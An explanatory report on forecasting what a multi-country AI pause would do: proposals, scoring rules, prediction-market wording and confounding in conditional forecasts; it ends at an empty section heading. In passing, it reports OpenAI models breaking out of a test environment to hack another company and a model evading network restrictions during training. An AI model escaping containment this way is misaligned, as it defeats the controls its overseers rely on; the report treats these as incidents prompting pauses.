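# Forecasting the effects of a multi-country AI pause, and how much confidence such forecasts deserve

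## What a multi-country AI pause is and what forecasting its effects involves

A multi-country AI pause is an agreement that binds at least the United States and China to halt or strictly limit the development of more capable frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the leading models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. As of December 2026 no such pause exists, but several groups have drafted terms for one, and people already predict that it would avert a catastrophe, crash the market, lead to secret programmes or become a permanent ban. These claims are forecasts even if no one attaches a number to them, and a reader can test them with the tools forecasters use for elections and wars.

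The effects of a pause depend heavily on its terms, so a specific example helps. In this report's example pause, the United States, China and the main chip-making states stop all training above a set compute limit for two years from 1 January 2028, and each can verify that the others have stopped. Compute is the processing capacity, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models.

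### What would stop, and what would carry on

Companies train a large model by running thousands of chips for months to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference. Pause proposals generally target large training runs, not inference. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez notes that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the current ones, though many people hear "slow down AI" and picture somebody unplugging ChatGPT.

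*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, describes a regime that permits inference only because existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor how people run it, even on small clusters of chips. A pause that starts in 2028 may therefore need more intrusive terms than one that started in 2025 would have.

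Research also matters, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If research continued at its old pace, that number would fall ninefold over the two years of the example pause. A company training exactly at the limit at the end of 2029 could then match a model that would have needed nine times the limit at the start of 2028. Capping training but not research therefore slows progress a good deal but doesn't stop it.

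Governments could instead let companies train any model they like but require them to hold finished models back for safety tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as slowing down, because capabilities inside the companies keep growing at the same rate. This seems right, and a release delay alone would not count as a pause under the definition above. The remaining option is to stop making chips that can train frontier models.

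### Why one country is not enough

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying AI restraint, explains the reasoning behind these estimates. A country that holds back alone becomes vulnerable. Two countries that hold back together both gain, but their agreement lasts only while each still has time to respond if the other advances in secret.

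ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, disputes part of this. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from released models and copy methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would therefore have less to learn from and copy. The article concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing a deal. This is a good argument against assuming that China would simply carry on at the same speed. It is weaker for a long halt, because two years is longer than either gap, and the article deals with milder measures such as limits on companies' compute.

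The chip-making states belong in the agreement because they control machines and factories that every frontier company needs, even if they have no frontier companies of their own.

### Three proposals

The strictest draft is an agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could wipe out humanity. The agreement limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in FLOP. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require the coalition's authorities to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the upper limit is below what at least one company has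 already used. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. States would also restrict research towards more capable general AI, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. Countries that defied the agreement would face sanctions and, if those failed, efforts to disrupt their projects.

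This halt has no end date and could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), a consensus that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to continue development. They leave the details open, which complicates forecasting because members must judge when the conditions are met and could decide too early or too late for reasons unrelated to safety.

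The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes a long slowdown that includes a pause. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", is a year-by-year story in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how this would work. Two governments take joint control of new chips, track down nearly all the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side may audit. Companies then keep training AI up to a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time.

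According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese account of Plan A, the two countries halt new models in 2029 and bring most of the world into a consortium by 2030. Capabilities then rise to the level of top human experts and are capped there from 2035 to 2039 while researchers, with a great deal of help from AI, work on alignment. From 2040 the limits loosen if the safety work has succeeded. Astral Codex Ten treats 2040 as a date chosen for the story's convenience and would wait until 2100 if trustworthy AI systems advised it. Plan A's economy grows at double-digit and even triple-digit annual rates because very capable AI is already at work in it, so the plan doesn't show what life would be like under the example pause, which halts AI at the 2028 level.

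More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published the third proposal, the "hardwired pause", as a working paper in early October 2026. Three of them explained in the Indian newspaper Mint that factories would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, some with one approved model built permanently into the circuits. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived. Researchers could still use training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" if they declared their work openly.

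The plan relies on a very narrow supply chain and on the size of frontier training runs. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author, said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be hard to pass off as some other activity. Fithian and his co-authors think the controls could sustain a pause for ten years or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Unlike MIRI's draft and Plan A, the Mint article offers no safety test for ending the pause. It acknowledges that governments might lose patience, that a poor census of existing chips could make the plan fail, and that companies with approved models could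 become privileged monopolists.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No government has adopted any of these plans, but the idea has quickly gained mainstream attention. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that development should slow.

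Amodei's essay was more cautious about international agreements than the headlines suggested. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* lists the levels of agreement he described, from most to least feasible. The first is a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, followed by testing models before release, and then a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. The last, which Amodei called the most difficult, is a full pause or a substantial limit on the overall rate of development.

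Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, and ChinaTalk's *Pacing the Frontier* reports that he called it a conspiracy. Nautilus reported after the October paper that the US and Chinese governments had both so far refused to slow AI through regulation. These refusals don't rule out an agreement, because a government that won't restrain its own companies may still accept a deal that also restrains its rival's. The AI Futures Project thinks China plausibly would, since it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

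On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which set out principles for American federal law, including risk assessments before each new training run and mandatory outside testing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller-scale research at the company continues. A forecaster can learn very little about an agreement between states from a delay that one company can cancel whenever it likes.

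### The vocabulary of forecasting

A forecast here is a probability, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage, that expresses how strongly someone expects an event. Someone who gives a 20% chance that the United States and China will sign a pause before 2028 thinks they probably won't, but wouldn't be very surprised if they did. If they do sign, that alone doesn't prove the 20% forecast wrong.

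The best starting point for a forecast is often a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class (a set of past cases similar enough to learn from). If 10 of 40 comparable treaties had lost a member within two years (the figures are invented), the base rate would be 25%. A forecaster would start there and adjust for whatever is unusual about the present case.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance and about ten happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If twenty-five happen, the forecaster's 20% was too low, because events given that rating happened about 50% of the time.

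The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score much more than cautious ones. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

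Good calibration is not enough for a good score. Suppose two of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave every event a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, but hasn't distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones. Another who gave 60% to the two that happened and 10% to the other eight gets a better score of 0.04.

### Whether a pause happens, and what it would do

People often treat these two questions as one. "It will never happen" is a forecast about politics, while "it would only help the cheats" is a forecast about consequences, and somebody can believe either without the other. To separate them, forecasters use a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds. Suppose a forecaster gives the example pause a 5% chance of starting on time and, if it does, a 60% chance of lasting its full two years. (Both numbers are again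 invented.) The chance of a completed pause is then 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know the 60%. That number is also harder to check, because there is a 95% chance that the pause won't start on time, in which case nobody will find out whether 60% was a sensible figure.

All three proposals are about the consequences of a pause rather than its likelihood. The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author of the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that the paper studies only the case where both countries want to pause if they can be confident that the other is pausing. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing. These assumptions are fair in a proposal, but they affect the results. Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten explains it, supposes that the United States makes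 only good decisions while every other country behaves naturally. The good outcomes in the story therefore come from a pause combined with an unusually wise American government, and a forecaster asked about a pause run by ordinary politicians has to discount some of those benefits.

The consequences themselves fall into four kinds, and the proposals already contain claims about each.

1. **Capabilities.** How much better would AI get during the halt, and how fast would it move afterwards? The threefold yearly gain from algorithms is one input, and research limits might or might not reduce it.
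2. **Compliance.** Would the members keep to the terms, and for how long? Fithian's argument from the size of training runs is a forecast that large-scale cheating would be very difficult. It gets weaker each year that training gets cheaper.
3. **The economy.** Scher and colleagues concede costs to industry and financial markets, while the hardwired pause's authors expect the American economy to avoid a crash. Both could be right, since share prices can fall a long way without a general slump.
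4. **Catastrophic risk.** Would a disaster on the scale of human extinction become less likely, or only come later? Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially compared with the present race and might still be too short. The answer leans on the other three, because a halt that leaks, or that members abandon after a year, buys much less time than its text promises.

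## Writing questions about a pause that can be scored

Nobody could score the forecast that "a pause would backfire". It could mean that secret programmes would overtake open ones, that companies would race ahead once the limit lifted, that markets would crash or that a disaster would become more likely. It has no deadline, so its defenders can always reply that the backfiring hasn't happened yet. It also lacks a baseline. If share prices fell 15% during a pause, a reader would need to know how far they would have fallen without one. And both sides could cite some outcomes as support. If inspectors caught a hidden training run after a year, opponents would say that countries cheat and supporters would say that inspection works.

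Any one of these faults makes a question useless for scoring. Loose wording can cause problems even in a question with none of these faults, as it did in a real contract on AI pauses.

### The Kalshi contract

On Kalshi, an American exchange, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents implies a chance of roughly 10%. A contract on whether a major AI company will pause research for safety reasons before 2027 stood at 10% on 3 June 2026, according to *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* on ClearMarket, a site that grades how such contracts settle. Only $4 had changed hands in the previous 24 hours, so the price was weak evidence of what anyone believed.

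The rules exist in two versions. Under the summary shown to traders, which Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* reproduces, Kalshi pays out if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development" for safety reasons, and the only accepted source is the New York Times. The full terms, Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, cover a pause on any model or in any other AI research, and they also accept announcements by the four companies. Neither version sets a minimum length or size, so under a literal reading, Kalshi would have to pay out if one of the companies shelved a small experiment for a day over a safety worry.

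A pause at OpenAI then tested the wording. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that other research and work on customer products also continued.

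OpenAI began a broader pause after a model got around network restrictions during training on 20 September. It stopped that run and then, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

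On the full terms, August looks like a plain Yes, because OpenAI itself announced that it had paused training and gave safety as the reason. The terms also bring the expiry date forward when a qualifying event occurs, so Kalshi should arguably have closed the contract that month. But a trader who had read only the summary could insist on an article in the New York Times, and Kalshi may review any outcome at its own discretion. No record of a settlement has turned up, nor any dated price later than the 10% of 3 June, so it isn't clear whether Kalshi has paid. (Solflare shows 13%, without a date.)

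A forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is terrible, if the contract settles as Yes, and 0.01, which is excellent, if it settles as No. OpenAI did the same things in either case, so the score would mostly measure how well the forecaster had guessed Kalshi's reading of "pause".

Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* has tighter wording, copied from the forecasting site Metaculus. A company had to announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size, citing safety, before 2026. If the deadline had been a year later, the word "all" would probably have ruled out the August pause, because OpenAI continued some training of its upcoming Astra model. The September halt comes much closer, but it might still fail because OpenAI drew the line at its most capable models rather than its largest runs.

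Unclear start and end dates also make a pause hard to score. OpenAI resumed "11 days" after its pause began, according to a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped a single run, but the wider halt came later. If a question had required a pause of at least ten days, the choice of start date could have decided the answer. The dates of the August slowdown were even less clear, because OpenAI would not say when it had begun or when normal pace would return, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*.

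On 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short on safety, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. This counts as a pause in "development" only if development includes release.

Kalshi can write tighter rules than these. Its contract on AI regulation, reproduced in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, lists the legal restrictions that count, such as bans on creating products that use large language models or limits on how companies train those models, and uses the Library of Congress as its source. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* classes this outcome as objective, whereas the pause contract depends on a consensus in reporting. A pause between countries should be easier to judge than a company's, since it would normally leave a public legal text.

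Loosely worded questions also mislead people who never trade on them. On 10 October, Polymarket traders put the chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month at 40%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that a pause of any duration would hit chip and power suppliers, but didn't say what the contract counted as a pause. A company can pause one large training run for two weeks and keep all its chips busy with other work.

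### Specifying the example pause

The economist Jason Abaluck (2026) offers a template for such questions in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. Abaluck proposes that AI models with access to companies' code and training runs should forecast disasters, and that regulators should intervene, most naturally with a pause, when the probabilities get too high. Each forecast must specify five things as precisely as a typical Polymarket or Kalshi contract would. As the case above shows, that standard is less strict than it sounds.

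The table gives Abaluck's own example beside a question about the example pause and share prices.

| Component | Abaluck's example | The example pause |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI opens GPT-7 to outside programmers before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | The example pause is in force on 1 January 2028 |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | The Nasdaq-100, a share index dominated by technology companies, closes at least 30% below its average for June 2027 |
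| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | 31 December 2028 |
| Scope | Worldwide | All companies in the index |
| Causal role | The incident would not have happened without GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially | Forecasters answer the same question for a world without the pause |

The last row departs from Abaluck's approach. Investigators might trace an attack to a particular model, but nobody can trace a fall in share prices to a treaty, so the question has to rely on a comparison. The template also has no row for the source of measurement, which here is the index's published closing prices.

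"The example pause is in force" also needs to be defined. The members are the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China would not sign a treaty with Taiwan as a state, so a separate binding commitment by Taiwan counts. If any of the six is missing on 1 January 2028, the question is void and nobody gets a score.

The members forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in total. This illustrative limit is a hundred times the upper limit in MIRI's draft. The total includes reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI paused in August, because companies could otherwise do an unlimited amount of it after the initial training. It also includes the compute used to train any earlier model that the company builds on, so that a company can't exceed the limit through several legal steps. Companies may keep running models that already exceed the limit but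 may not train them further. Algorithm research and chip production continue.

A joint inspectorate has access to every site with the equivalent of 1,000 or more H100 chips and publishes a report each quarter. At about 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 1,000 of them would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. A smaller site could not break the limit on its own within the two years, though several linked sites might. The condition requires only that inspectors have access, because also requiring them to find full compliance would settle any question about cheating in advance.

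The halt is scheduled to end on 31 December 2029, but the condition requires only that it start. Forecasters who assumed the halt would last the full two years would have excluded every case in which it collapsed early, which are the cases that worry sceptics most.

The comparison is a "no pause" world, in which no agreement between the United States and China limits frontier training at any time in 2028 or 2029. It may still have national laws and voluntary halts like OpenAI's, since not every company was still training at full speed in 2026.

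### Four questions

With the pause specified, "it would backfire" can become four questions, one for each kind of effect.

1. **Capabilities.** By 31 December 2030, a year after the halt ends, will any publicly available model complete at least half of a sealed set of tasks, all of which the best public model of 31 December 2027 failed? An independent testing body writes and keeps the tasks.
2. **Compliance.** Before 1 January 2030, will the inspectorate publicly confirm that somebody in a member's territory has broken the training limit?
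3. **The economy.** Will the Nasdaq-100 fall as the table describes by 31 December 2028?
4. **Catastrophic risk.** Before 1 January 2036, will a United Nations inquiry find that an AI system contributed substantially to an incident that killed at least 1 million people?

A forecaster answers the questions on capabilities, the economy and catastrophe twice, once assuming the pause happens and once assuming it doesn't. Suppose the answers on capabilities are 70% with the pause and 90% without, meaning the forecaster expects AI to be less advanced at the end of 2030 in worlds that paused. The reverse would support the claim that a pause backfires by setting off a race. The gap between the two answers can't be treated as the causal effect of the pause, because worlds in which governments sign may differ in other ways.

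The compliance question has no second version, since nobody can break a limit that doesn't exist. It also measures only confirmed cheating. If there is a 20% chance that somebody cheats, and the inspectors would confirm half of real breaches and never raise a false alarm, the chance of a Yes is only 10%. A low forecast may therefore reflect doubts about the inspectors rather than trust in the members.

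The answer to the question on share prices can depend on the baseline date. Suppose the index averages 100 in June 2027, falls to 80 by the end of the year as investors learn that the talks are succeeding, and bottoms out at 68 in March 2028. The fall is 32% from June 2027, which makes the answer Yes, but only 15% from the day before the pause starts, which makes it No. Opponents of the pause could accurately quote the first figure and supporters the second. The earlier baseline is better because markets react to news of an agreement, not to the day it takes effect. The announcement date can't be the baseline because the question must also be scored for a world without a pause, where there is no announcement.

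The catastrophe question may take eight years to resolve, and a single outcome would be little evidence of how well calibrated the forecaster is. Abaluck suggests applying the same template to more frequent events, such as model releases, test results and security incidents short of disaster. For a pause, forecasters could start with whether the US and Chinese governments will publish a joint text on training limits by a given date.

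### Averaging over possible designs

In principle, as Abaluck notes, policymakers need to know how a rule would change the risk, but such forecasts depend heavily on the details of the rule. Nobody yet knows which details governments would choose. A forecaster can deal with this by listing the possible designs and weighting each by its probability:

P(effect) = sum over designs of P(design) × P(effect given design)

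The designs must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%, so the table usually needs a row for all other designs. The example below uses invented figures to apply the formula to the 30% fall in share prices, assuming that some multi-country pause starts on 1 January 2028.

| Design | Chance that countries choose it | Chance of the fall under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very low limit, as in MIRI's draft | 10% | 60% | 6% |
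| The example pause | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| A limit that rises over time, as in Plan A | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Anything else | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 23% |

An investor who has no say in the design should use the 23%, but a government choosing between designs should instead compare the rows, which range from 10% to 60%.

The table also helps show where forecasters disagree. Suppose a second forecaster accepts every figure in the third column but gives the four designs chances of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. That forecaster's total is 40%. The two totals differ only because the forecasters disagree about which pause governments would choose, though they could seem to disagree about what a pause would do to markets.

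## Separating the effects of a pause from the events that would bring it about

Governments are most likely to agree to a pause when AI already looks dangerous. A forecast of what happens if they pause is therefore partly a forecast about whatever alarmed them, and it can make a pause look harmful even when the forecaster believes a pause would help.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* includes two forecasts from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, of the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The chance was 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause on frontier training before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. According to Opus 5's written reasoning, such a law had only a 1.5% chance of passing, because a president and Congress opposed to regulation would pass one within weeks only after a severe shock, and that shock would probably also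 have caused the damage. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, considers this a good answer to the wrong question. That seems fair, because a senator deciding how to vote wants to know what the law would do, and the 62% mostly reflects the events that would lead to its passage.

### Seeing a pause and causing one

The usual notation for a conditional forecast is P(C | pause), the probability of a catastrophe C given a pause. C might be an AI-related incident that kills at least 1 million people. The forecast covers only the futures in which the countries pause.

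P(C | do(pause)) is the chance of a catastrophe if somebody brought about a pause regardless of whether events were pushing governments towards one. The causal effect of a pause is the difference between P(C | do(pause)) and P(C | do(no pause)).

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, uses vitamin D to illustrate the gap between correlation and causation. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all. The 56% figure can help a life insurer estimate a customer's risk of death, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to take vitamin D.

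With a pause, the gap can be large enough to reverse the answer. In the example below, the figures are invented, and the world will be in one of two states by the end of 2027, alarming or calm.

| | Alarming world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this world | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the countries pause | 40% | 3% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 25% | 7% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 40% | 10% |

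In 300 of 1,000 imagined futures, the world is alarming, and the countries pause in 120 of those. In the other 700, the world is calm, and the countries pause in 21. That makes 141 futures with a pause, of which about 31 contain a catastrophe, so P(C | pause) is about 22%. Of the 859 futures without a pause, about 140 contain a catastrophe, so P(C | no pause) is about 16%.

In this example, a pause lowers the risk in both the alarming and the calm futures. If the countries paused in all 1,000 futures, there would be 75 catastrophes in the alarming ones and 49 in the calm ones, or 12.4% overall. If they never paused, there would be 120 and 70, or 19%. The pause therefore cuts the risk by 6.6 percentage points on average, even though comparing 22% with 16% would suggest that it adds six.

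The two calculations for a pause use the same risks and differ only in the weights:

P(C | pause) = 0.85 × 25% + 0.15 × 7% ≈ 22%

P(C | do(pause)) = 0.30 × 25% + 0.70 × 7% = 12.4%

The alarming world gets a weight of 0.85 in the first line because 120 of the 141 pauses happen there. In the second it gets 0.30, its probability before anyone knows whether the countries will pause. Because pauses happen mostly in the alarming world, the conditional forecasts would differ widely even if a pause did nothing. If the risk were 40% in the alarming world and 10% in the other, with or without a pause, the forecasts would be about 36% with a pause and 16% without.

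The 6.6-point average is the right figure for a government that must commit now, before it knows whether things will look alarming at the end of 2027. A government that can wait until then should use the figure for the conditions it observes, which is a benefit of 15 points if things look alarming and 3 if they don't.

### What forecasters expect to trigger a pause

The example assumes that danger makes a pause much more likely, and the few real forecasts on this point agree. In Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran until the end of 2024, 28 forecasters answered two linked questions about whether somebody would pause the training of a language model over a dangerous capability. They gave a 3% chance if a model passed a test of autonomous replication before 2025, and a 1% chance if none did. Passing meant roughly that the model could copy itself and keep itself running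 without human help. No model passed, so Metaculus annulled the first question and resolved the second as No.

News of a pause would also be evidence that a model has passed the test. If a pause is three times as likely when a model has passed, the news should triple the odds that one has. Someone who had put the chance at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should raise it to 25% (3 to 9) on hearing of the pause, before the pause has had time to affect anything. The factor of three is imprecise because the forecasts of 3% and 1% are rounded. The unrounded forecasts could differ by a factor of anywhere from less than two to nearly seven.

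An older set of forecasts gives the same ratio. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that they gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit the compute used in training runs by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. To count as a moderate catastrophe, an event only had to provoke a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In one of the workshop's written scenarios, terrorists use a model at the level of GPT-5 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the news coverage pushes governments into a pause.

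The workshop also shows how easily people mistake a conditional forecast for a causal claim. Participants gave a 90% chance that AI agents built on language models would start to improve themselves if no rule stopped the models from calling themselves through their makers' APIs, and 67% if such a rule existed. Aldred concluded that raising the chance of the rule could have a high impact, which may be true, but the 23-point gap doesn't establish it. If lawmakers would pass the rule mainly after a scare, the 67% describes unusually risky worlds, and the rule's real effect could be larger than the gap. The effect could also be smaller, because lawmakers who pass one careful rule may tend to pass others that account for part of the gap. Each question got only five or six answers on average, so it would be unwise to rely on the figures in any case.

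A larger and more recent survey comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from foreign policy experts, collected between April and June 2026. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, and only 9% expected an accident to make little difference. The Council recruited mainly among its own members, 84% of respondents who gave a location were in North America, and "more coherent governance" covers much more than a pause. The survey is still decent evidence that informed people expect accidents and agreements to occur together.

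The survey result is weaker evidence that an accident is the most likely route to an agreement, although Brandt and Segal summarise it that way in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. The survey question was about what an accident would do, and a respondent can expect a big effect from an event they consider unlikely.

OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 also fit this pattern, since each followed a security failure. Abaluck's plan to let risk forecasts trigger a pause would make the pattern part of the policy. Anyone who later compared paused months with ordinary ones would find more danger in the paused months, because high forecast risk would have triggered the pause.

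### When the bias favours the pause

Conditional forecasts can make a pause look better or worse than it is, so a forecaster can't correct them by always adjusting in the same direction. In the Council's survey, 53% of respondents thought that a conflict between the United States and China would fragment AI governance. Brandt and Segal add that open conflict would probably speed up AI development and put a deal between the two countries out of reach. Conflict would thus make a pause less likely and the world more dangerous. Conditional forecasts would then make a pause look safer than it is, because the futures without one would include most of the wars.

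Suppose, again with invented figures, that the world is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. The countries have a 20% chance of pausing in the friendly world and a 2% chance in the hostile one. The risk of catastrophe is 10% in the friendly world and 30% in the hostile one, and a pause changes neither figure. The conditional forecasts are then about 12% with a pause and 21% without. As in the vitamin D example, the pause appears to help, here by cutting the risk almost in half, even though it has no effect on the risk.

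Both biases probably apply to a real pause, and nobody knows which is stronger. A forecaster should therefore write down what would make governments sign an agreement before deciding which way to correct the forecast.

### The dispute over decision markets

Forecasters have argued about this problem mostly in connection with decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 to advise people facing a choice. For a pause, an exchange would run two contracts. The first would pay $1 if a catastrophe happened by a set date, but would refund its buyers if the countries did not pause. The second would pay on the same terms but refund its buyers if the countries did pause. Hanson calls governing by such prices futarchy.

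In the two-world example, well-informed traders would correctly price the first contract at about 22 cents and the second at about 16. Buyers of the first contract get a refund in nearly every calm future, so they price it mainly for alarming ones. A government that chose the option with the lower price would reject a pause that would have helped it.

Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, found the same ambiguity in a live play-money market. Prices implied an 18% chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought traders probably feared the no-fly zone itself. But the prices would look the same if the zone were harmless and its declaration merely revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had believed. Dynomight credits Anders_H's 2015 post,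 *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with first stating the general problem.

Dynomight argues in a later post that letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on both, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and everybody who bet on the other coin gets a refund. Suppose traders will learn which way B always lands before trading closes. If it always lands heads, its price rises above A's, the organiser flips it and its buyers collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price falls below A's and its buyers get their money back. Someone who buys B at 90 cents therefore can't lose money, so traders bid its price far above A's, even though A is slightly the better coin.

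Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as the organiser cancels all bets below some price. If two traders disagree only about the cases in which the organiser cancels the bets, any payout rule gives them the same expected return, so they will offer the same price despite their disagreement.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson agrees that conditional and causal estimates can differ, but only when the decision draws on information that market prices don't reflect, and he argues that the difference rarely changes which option looks better. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* traces the bias to a particular order of events, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and only then does somebody decide. Hanson would remove the middle step by having organisers announce when the decision will be made, read the prices just before it, and let people with inside knowledge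 trade.

Somebody has run the coin experiment, and the result fits both Dynomight's and Hanson's arguments. Hanson quotes Dynomight's account, in which traders did bid B well above A, but the prices were right by the time the market closed. Dynomight then described a version in which the market might close on any day without warning, so the bias would last to the end. Hanson agreed that those prices would mislead and suggested splitting the choice into a series of smaller ones, each with its own market and a third option of waiting.

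The remaining disagreement is about how often real decisions can avoid the bad order of events. A decision to pause seems unable to avoid it, at least for now, because any price quoted in December 2026 for a pause in 2028 comes before a year of new information and a decision by officials who know things that traders don't. Hanson's own argument is therefore a reason to distrust that price. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda that reviews some of the academic work, adds another. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed that in some kinds of decision market, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by steering it towards the worse option.

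### What a forecaster can do about one global decision

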